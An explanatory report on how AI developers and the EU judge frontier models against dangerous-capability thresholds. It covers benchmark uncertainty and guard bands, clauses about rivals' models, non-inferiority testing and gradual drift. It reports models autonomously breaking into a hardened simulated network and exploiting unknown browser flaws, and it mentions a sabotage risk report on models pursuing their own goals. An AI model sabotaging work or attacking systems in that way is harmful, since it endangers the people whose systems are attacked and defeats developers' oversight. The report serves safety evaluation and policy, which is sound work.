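| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The thresholds are based on human scores. The virology threshold, 31%, is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile in a group of 36. Astra scores so far above it that no plausible guard band for measurement uncertainty would change the result. OpenAI now uses SecureBio's harder version of the virology test.

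Astra scored 45.4% on ProtocolQA, which is below the line but not by enough for the result to be secure. Chance contributes an uncertainty of up to 4.8 points. Allowing only for chance, the acceptance limit is about 46.1%, and Astra passes narrowly. Adding 4 points of uncertainty for the choice of harness lowers the limit to 43.7%, and Astra fails. The lower score of 41.4% would pass under either limit.

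The 54% is also less certain than it looks, because it is the 80th percentile of only 19 scientists, or about the fourth-best score. If the 19 are a random sample of such scientists and each took the whole test, the 95% confidence interval for the true 80th percentile runs from the eighth-best score to the best.

The tacit-knowledge result depends on how refusals are counted. By OpenAI's figures, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly (63%), and counting its 16 refusals as correct raises the total to 54 (90%). OpenAI counts them that way to get an upper bound, because a model trained to refuse may still be able to answer. This is sensible when the direction of the error is known, but the range is too wide to show how capable the model is. Testing a version without the refusal training would narrow it.

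Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI said that it may retire two of the tests because they may be saturated, and that laboratory studies with real people might still change the conclusion. Astra scored below the threshold for the Critical level on four newer tests, in which a model predicts how proteins and viruses will behave.

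OpenAI's caution seems right here, and keeping the High safeguards probably added little work because earlier models already had them. But OpenAI reports a count of tests and a conclusion without a rule that connects them, so readers can't tell whether two tests out of four would have been enough, or whether a pass on ProtocolQA could ever outweigh the other results.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

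Anthropic had a harder case in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It decided that the model had not, but wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, so that it would not rely only on the subjective assessments. It published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic thus did much of the work required above the threshold while classifying the model as below it. This is a reasonable response to a result near the threshold,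 and it serves as a guard band, or safety margin, without a specified numerical size.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It clarified the new threshold for automated research in April and revised it in July, acknowledging that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Among other things, Anthropic decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI progress stayed at a constant speed, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. Anthropic published the changes and its reasons for them, but an outsider who compares a decision from February with one from August still has to check whether any difference comes from the model or from the threshold.

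### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

GPT-6 Astra was rated Critical in cybersecurity. It had a perfect score on the original ExploitBench but scored 39.0% on the newer version, which contains only 20 flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The 39.0% has an uncertainty of up to 11 points from chance alone.

The two versions led to opposite results under a simple pass mark of 50%, but a guard band removes that conflict. The acceptance limit for the 20-item test would be about 32%, so Astra's 39% fails too. The band is wide because a 20-item test is imprecise, and the burden of that uncertainty falls on the developer who wants to clear the model.

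OpenAI didn't use such a rule. It relied mainly on the attacks that Astra built under experts' direction against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI also reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the 20-item test itself. This is stronger evidence than any percentage because the threshold is about finding unknown flaws in hardened systems, which Astra did. The experts still had to decide whether a browser, an operating system and some further flaws amount to "many" systems.

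Irregular's external evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, Elite. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have cited the zero on Elite, and the threshold's wording would not have clearly contradicted it. The Hard challenges were also apparently easier for Astra than the Medium ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor basis for setting a limit.

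In December, the UK's AI Security Institute published a further check, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers planned it against likely threats, had its security reviewed and left no deliberate way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an infrastructure problem stopped its last run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

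The institute said in its blog post on the test that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The result bears most directly on the second condition, that a model can attack a hardened target when given a broad goal. It also clearly separates the model rated High from the two rated Critical.

Thesis9 lists several reasons for caution. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Switching off the safeguards is right for a test of capability. The missing defenders and the head start both made the task easier than a real attack, so the uncertainty budget should count them as errors that could overstate the model's capability.

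The 12 runs are also limited evidence about other networks. If they were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is above 78% with 95% confidence. But all 12 were attacks on the same network, so Zero Energy counts as a single item when estimating how often the model could break into hardened networks in general. A thirteenth run on it would add much less to that estimate than a first run on a second network.

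## Judging a new model against one already released

A developer can avoid some of the argument about where a capability threshold lies by comparing its new model with a reference model that people can already use. If the reference model's risk is acceptable and the new model is no more capable, the new model's risk should be acceptable too.

A's choice of reference model matters a lot. A knows its own previous model well and has assessed it in full. It may know little more about B's model than the scores in a launch table, and B may have taken a risk it shouldn't have when it released the model.

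### Clauses about rivals' models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. The clause dates from April 2025, and OpenAI attaches four conditions to it:

1. It must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
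3. It must assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The full framework adds that it will share information to support this claim.

Rivals' models can also affect an ordinary release decision. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it must, under the framework, consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed a threshold. OpenAI applies the four conditions only to a formal adjustment, so considering baseline risk in this way doesn't require a public acknowledgement.

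Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the clause by saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told them that competitive pressure, rather than safety, governs the company's decisions. OpenAI included the fourth condition to prevent such a race, and it does stop OpenAI's safeguards from becoming weaker than the rival's. But if every developer had the same clause, they could all weaken their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful one, because "more protective" could mean only slightly more.

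The first condition is also hard to meet. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research group GovAI, points out that a developer would have to establish both that the rival's model has crossed a threshold and that its safeguards are weaker. Developers struggle to do this even for their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. A rival may also keep some safeguards secret, and its published scores may come from tests that aren't comparable.

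When scores are uncertain, it is safer for A to overestimate its own model's capability but underestimate B's. Overestimating its own model leads A to add unnecessary safeguards, while overestimating B's may lead it to remove necessary ones. The guard band for B's model therefore goes above the limit instead of below it. With the 50% limit and the combined uncertainty of 5 points from the earlier example, A could clear its own model only at 41.8% or below, but should count B's model as over the limit only at 58.2% or above.

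Anthropic's current policy also makes some of its commitments depend on competitors, but mostly toward more caution. Two of these commitments apply to models that can automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds their safety. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and that it could introduce at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

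None of these commitments covers a close race with a careless competitor, as OpenAI's clause does. In such a race, Anthropic may argue that its models add relatively little to the risk from other developers' models. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, not just the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

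This is a large change from Anthropic's first policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Williams and colleagues describe how the 2023 text allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. By October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

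The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes comparison with rival models a normal part of decisions about models that people could misuse. Google considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. The passage doesn't include promises like OpenAI's to announce an adjustment and to stay more protective than the rival. Under the framework, matching the security of similar models can be enough for protecting model weights against theft.

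In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found related wording at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's critical threshold applied only if a harmful scenario wouldn't occur without "this particular model". Read literally, that threshold could exclude two equally dangerous models from different companies, because an attacker who lacked one could use the other. Microsoft compared its models with other available tools, including models with downloadable weights, and Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools. By contrast, the passage on accepting risk in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) relies on risk tiers and safety margins and doesn't mention rivals' models.

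### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

The EU's code of practice sets stricter rules for the reference model. Developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's rules for comparing models are in an appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* and apply separately to each risk, so a new model could count as similar to its predecessor for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

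A "safe reference model" has to meet three conditions. First, it must either have gone on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have been through the code's full risk assessment, with the developer finding the risk acceptable and sending a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. Second, the developer must have enough information about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable.

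The code assumes that a developer has enough information about its own models, but it assumes the same about another company's model only if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. B could hardly meet that standard for A's closed model, so under the code it probably could not rely on a score four points below A's to argue that its own model needs no stronger safeguards.

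The older models that qualify without an assessment include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This exception is now of little use to leading developers, because their new models are far more capable than anything on sale in mid-2025.

To count as "similarly safe or safer", the new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. It must also have no known difference from the reference model in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk. Finally, it must score no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on all relevant benchmarks of both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

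GPT-6 Astra shows why the code calls for both kinds of benchmark. It initially scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's general index, but far higher on OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench.

The benchmarks may be "light-weight", but they must be at least state of the art. The code doesn't give a number for the negligible margin, but it requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to account for measurement error and missing information about the reference model. The less precise the test, the smaller the measured gap should have to be, although the code leaves the calculation to the developer.

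Passing the test removes three duties:

- The developer no longer has to have independent evaluators test the model for that risk before release.
- After release, it no longer has to give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to their reasoning.
- If the model passes for every identified risk, the developer doesn't have to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, which the code otherwise requires for a company's most capable models.

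Most of the other evaluation duties remain, though the developer needn't repeat earlier work that still applies. Its tests must be rigorous and reproducible, and its testers need suitable qualifications, enough computing power and access to a version of the model with minimal safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must justify the comparison and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

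The comparison also has to remain valid after release. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or do everything it skipped. The reference could lose its status just because testing improves. Suppose it scored 44% when A assessed it, but a better harness now gets 51% from the same model. A new model that also scores 51% is similar to the reference, but both are now over A's 50% threshold. Rerunning the reference in the new harness is still right, because comparing the new model's 51% with the old 44% would make better testing look like greater capability.

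One exemption in the code depends on other companies' models. A developer doesn't have to meet the code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable one. Williams and colleagues think this clearly permits comparisons with competitors' models when deciding on security, but they find it less clear whether the EU's rules permit them for other safeguards.

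### Why finding no difference isn't enough

Drug regulators have long experience with claims that a new product is about as good as an old one. If an effective drug exists, it can be unethical to give some patients a placebo, so a trial compares the new drug with the old one. The company may want to show only that its drug isn't much worse, perhaps because the new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects.

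An ordinary significance test can't show that two drugs are equally good, because it assumes they are unless the data strongly contradict it. Small trials, like small benchmarks, rarely show a significant difference, so if the lack of one counted as success, companies would have a reason to run the smallest trials they could.

Before a non-inferiority trial, the company and the regulator agree on a margin, which is the largest loss of benefit they would accept. The trial reverses the burden of proof, because the new drug is assumed to be worse by at least that margin unless the company shows otherwise. The company does this by showing that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin. An equivalence test sets a margin on both sides. Makers of generic drugs, for example, usually have to show that the body absorbs their version neither much less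 nor much more than the original.

For dangerous capabilities, the developer has to show that the new model isn't more capable than the reference by more than the margin. The test needs no lower limit, because being worse at building weapons doesn't make a model more dangerous.

Suppose A's new model scores 1 point above the reference on a test of dangerous skills. The standard error of the difference is 2 points, and A has set a margin of 3 points. An ordinary test gives z = 1/2 = 0.5, so the difference is nowhere near significant. The one-sided 95% upper bound is

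1 + 1.645 × 2 ≈ 4.3 points.

The new model could plausibly be 4.3 points more capable, which is more than the margin allows, so A hasn't shown that the models are similar. Drug regulators usually require a one-sided confidence level of 97.5%, which would raise the upper bound from 4.3 to 4.9 points.

The table compares the two rules for a new model that is exactly as capable as the reference and for one that is really 4 points more capable.

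| Standard error of the difference | Equal model passes "not significantly higher" | Model 4 points ahead passes it | Equal model passes the 3-point margin | Model 4 points ahead passes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 points | 97.5% | 83% | 19% | 3% |
| 2.0 points | 97.5% | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| 1.2 points | 97.5% | 8% | 80% | 1% |

A developer with a more dangerous model benefits from a small, noisy test under the ordinary rule, whereas with the margin, a precise test benefits a developer whose model really is similar. Cutting the standard error from 2 points to 1.2 takes almost three times as many items, if other conditions stay the same.

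The EU code requires the new model to pass all the relevant benchmarks, which makes precision even more important. If A uses ten benchmarks and their results are independent, an equally capable model has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring at or below the reference on every one. Even with a 3-point margin and a standard error of 1.2 points, it passes all ten only 11% of the time. To raise that to 80%, A would need a standard error of about 0.8 points on each benchmark. But A doesn't need the Bonferroni correction here, because a model that is too capable in one area would still have to pass the benchmark for that area, and adding more benchmarks doesn't make that easier.

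### Choosing the margin

A drug trial's margin comes from evidence of how well the old drug works. Suppose earlier trials show that it saves at least 6 more lives per 1,000 patients than a placebo. A new drug that saves 6 fewer than the old one might be no better than a placebo, so the margin has to be smaller than 6. Regulators often want the new drug to keep at least half of the old one's benefit, which would make the margin 3 lives per 1,000.

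The threshold is the closest equivalent to a placebo in a capability comparison. If the reference model scored 44% and the threshold is 50%, a 6-point margin would allow the new model to reach the threshold, and a 3-point margin would allow it to get halfway there. But the 44% has a combined uncertainty of 5 points in the earlier uncertainty budget, which may leave no room for a margin. Comparing a new model with an older one therefore avoids the question of where the threshold lies only if the older model is comfortably below it.

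Another weakness of non-inferiority trials is that carelessness tends to make two drugs look alike. If half the patients forget to take their pills, those patients will do badly on either drug. Many things can make two AI models look alike in the same way, including weak elicitation, refusals and saturated benchmarks. The easier version of the virology test, for instance, hid o3's lead over o1.

Some trials comparing a new drug with an old one also give a third group a placebo, if that is ethical, to check that the trial can detect a difference. If the old drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial couldn't have detected a difference between the two drugs either. A developer could similarly add a third model that it knows to be somewhat more capable than the reference. If the test doesn't separate that model from the reference, a small gap between the reference and the new model means very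 little.

### How small steps add up

Suppose A assesses one model in full and then releases five more, each 2 points more capable than the one before. If a model passes by scoring no more than 3 points above its predecessor, all five pass, given a precise enough test. Yet the fifth is 10 points above the model that A assessed in full. If that model scored 44%, the third release reaches the 50% threshold and the fifth scores 54%.

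Drug researchers call the same problem biocreep. A slightly worse drug becomes the standard for the next trial, and after this has happened several times, a company could win approval for a drug no better than a placebo. Researchers guard against this mainly by comparing new drugs with one whose benefit is well established, rather than with the most recently approved one.

The equivalent for AI is to keep the last fully assessed model as the reference until another model has been fully assessed. A's second release would then score 4 points above the reference, which exceeds the margin, so A would have to assess it in full. If it passed, it could become the new reference, because A would have checked it against the threshold and not just against its predecessor.

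Roughly speaking, Google's framework involves checking later versions of a model for material increases in capability since the last version that had a full assessment. If several updates in a row skip the full assessment, Google still compares the next one with that same version.

The EU code seems less secure against drift. A model that passes as similar still has to complete the code's risk assessment, but once the AI Office has the report, that model apparently qualifies as a reference itself. The next model could then pass by being similar to that one, and a chain of models could go on sale with only the first having to be tested by independent evaluators. The condition that there be no other grounds for concern might prevent this, but a fixed reference would be clearer.

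OpenAI's framework has a narrower exemption. When OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model that is below the High threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. A series of small updates could add up to a significant increase without any single update giving such a reason, so OpenAI would need to compare each updated model with the original.

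A fixed reference also gives more precise results. If each of the five comparisons has an independent standard error of 2 points, the total gap found by adding them up has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Comparing the fifth model directly with the first keeps the standard error at 2 points. To do this, A has to keep the old model running, which costs money, and retest it whenever the harness changes. When the benchmark saturates, A also has to test the old model on the replacement benchmark.

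Drift can also happen between companies. If company A releases a model 2 points above company B's, and B answers with one 2 points above A's, each can truthfully say that its model added little to what was already available. Williams and colleagues compare this to a boiling frog, and warn that standards could also fall suddenly if one careless release led several companies to lower their safeguards at once. A baseline tied to a date prevents the gradual drift because it doesn't move when rivals release new models. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is tied to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline.

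### Added risk or an absolute limit

The best argument for judging a new model by the risk it adds is that a safeguard does little good if attackers can easily use another model instead. If anyone can download a model that explains how to attack a water plant, a filter on a new model that is equally capable mostly inconveniences honest users. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped building AI while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks most useful for models that add risk beyond existing tools.

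Added risk is also usually easier to measure. Nobody knows the yearly chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, but A can compare how far two models get with the same attack.

Other industries also use relative standards. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But regulators have already judged the existing railways safe enough, whereas an AI developer may be comparing its model with a product whose safety no regulator has approved. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

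A new model can also add risk even when an equally capable one is already available. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of users, so removing a safeguard from a popular chatbot matters even if an obscure chatbot never had it. Attackers can combine models with different strengths. Small increases in risk also accumulate. If existing models create a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack and each new release adds 0.2 percentage points, twenty releases raise it to 5%.

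The argument from added risk seems strongest when the other model has downloadable weights, because nobody can take those back. It is much weaker for a closed model, whose developer could still add safeguards or withdraw it. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between the two, and it doesn't require the company to restore its own safeguards if the other developer improves theirs.

To support a claim about added risk, developer A has to test both models on the same items, with comparable elicitation and safeguards off, and put an upper bound on the gap. If the claim is about a rival's weak safeguards, A also has to measure how much effort it takes to bypass them and compare that with the effort needed to bypass its own. A can do all of this for a model with downloadable weights. For developer B's closed model, A would need B's cooperation or an independent laboratory with access to both models,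 because ordinary access usually includes the safeguards.

A can use an absolute limit without access to anyone else's model. To do so, A needs evidence of what people can do with its own model in practice, such as experiments with and without the model's help, and an estimate of how many people might try to cause harm and how much they could do. A then needs a threshold and a guard band. All of these are harder to establish than a gap between two scores, and the estimate of harm may be little better than an informed guess.

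In its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge any significant absolute risk from its models, even when a Risk Report relies on added risk. Suppose A's model scores 58% on the test with the 50% threshold, and B has already released the weights of a model that scores 60%, without safeguards. A might reasonably conclude that its release adds little risk. Under a policy like Anthropic's, it would still have to tell the public that its model is probably over the threshold.
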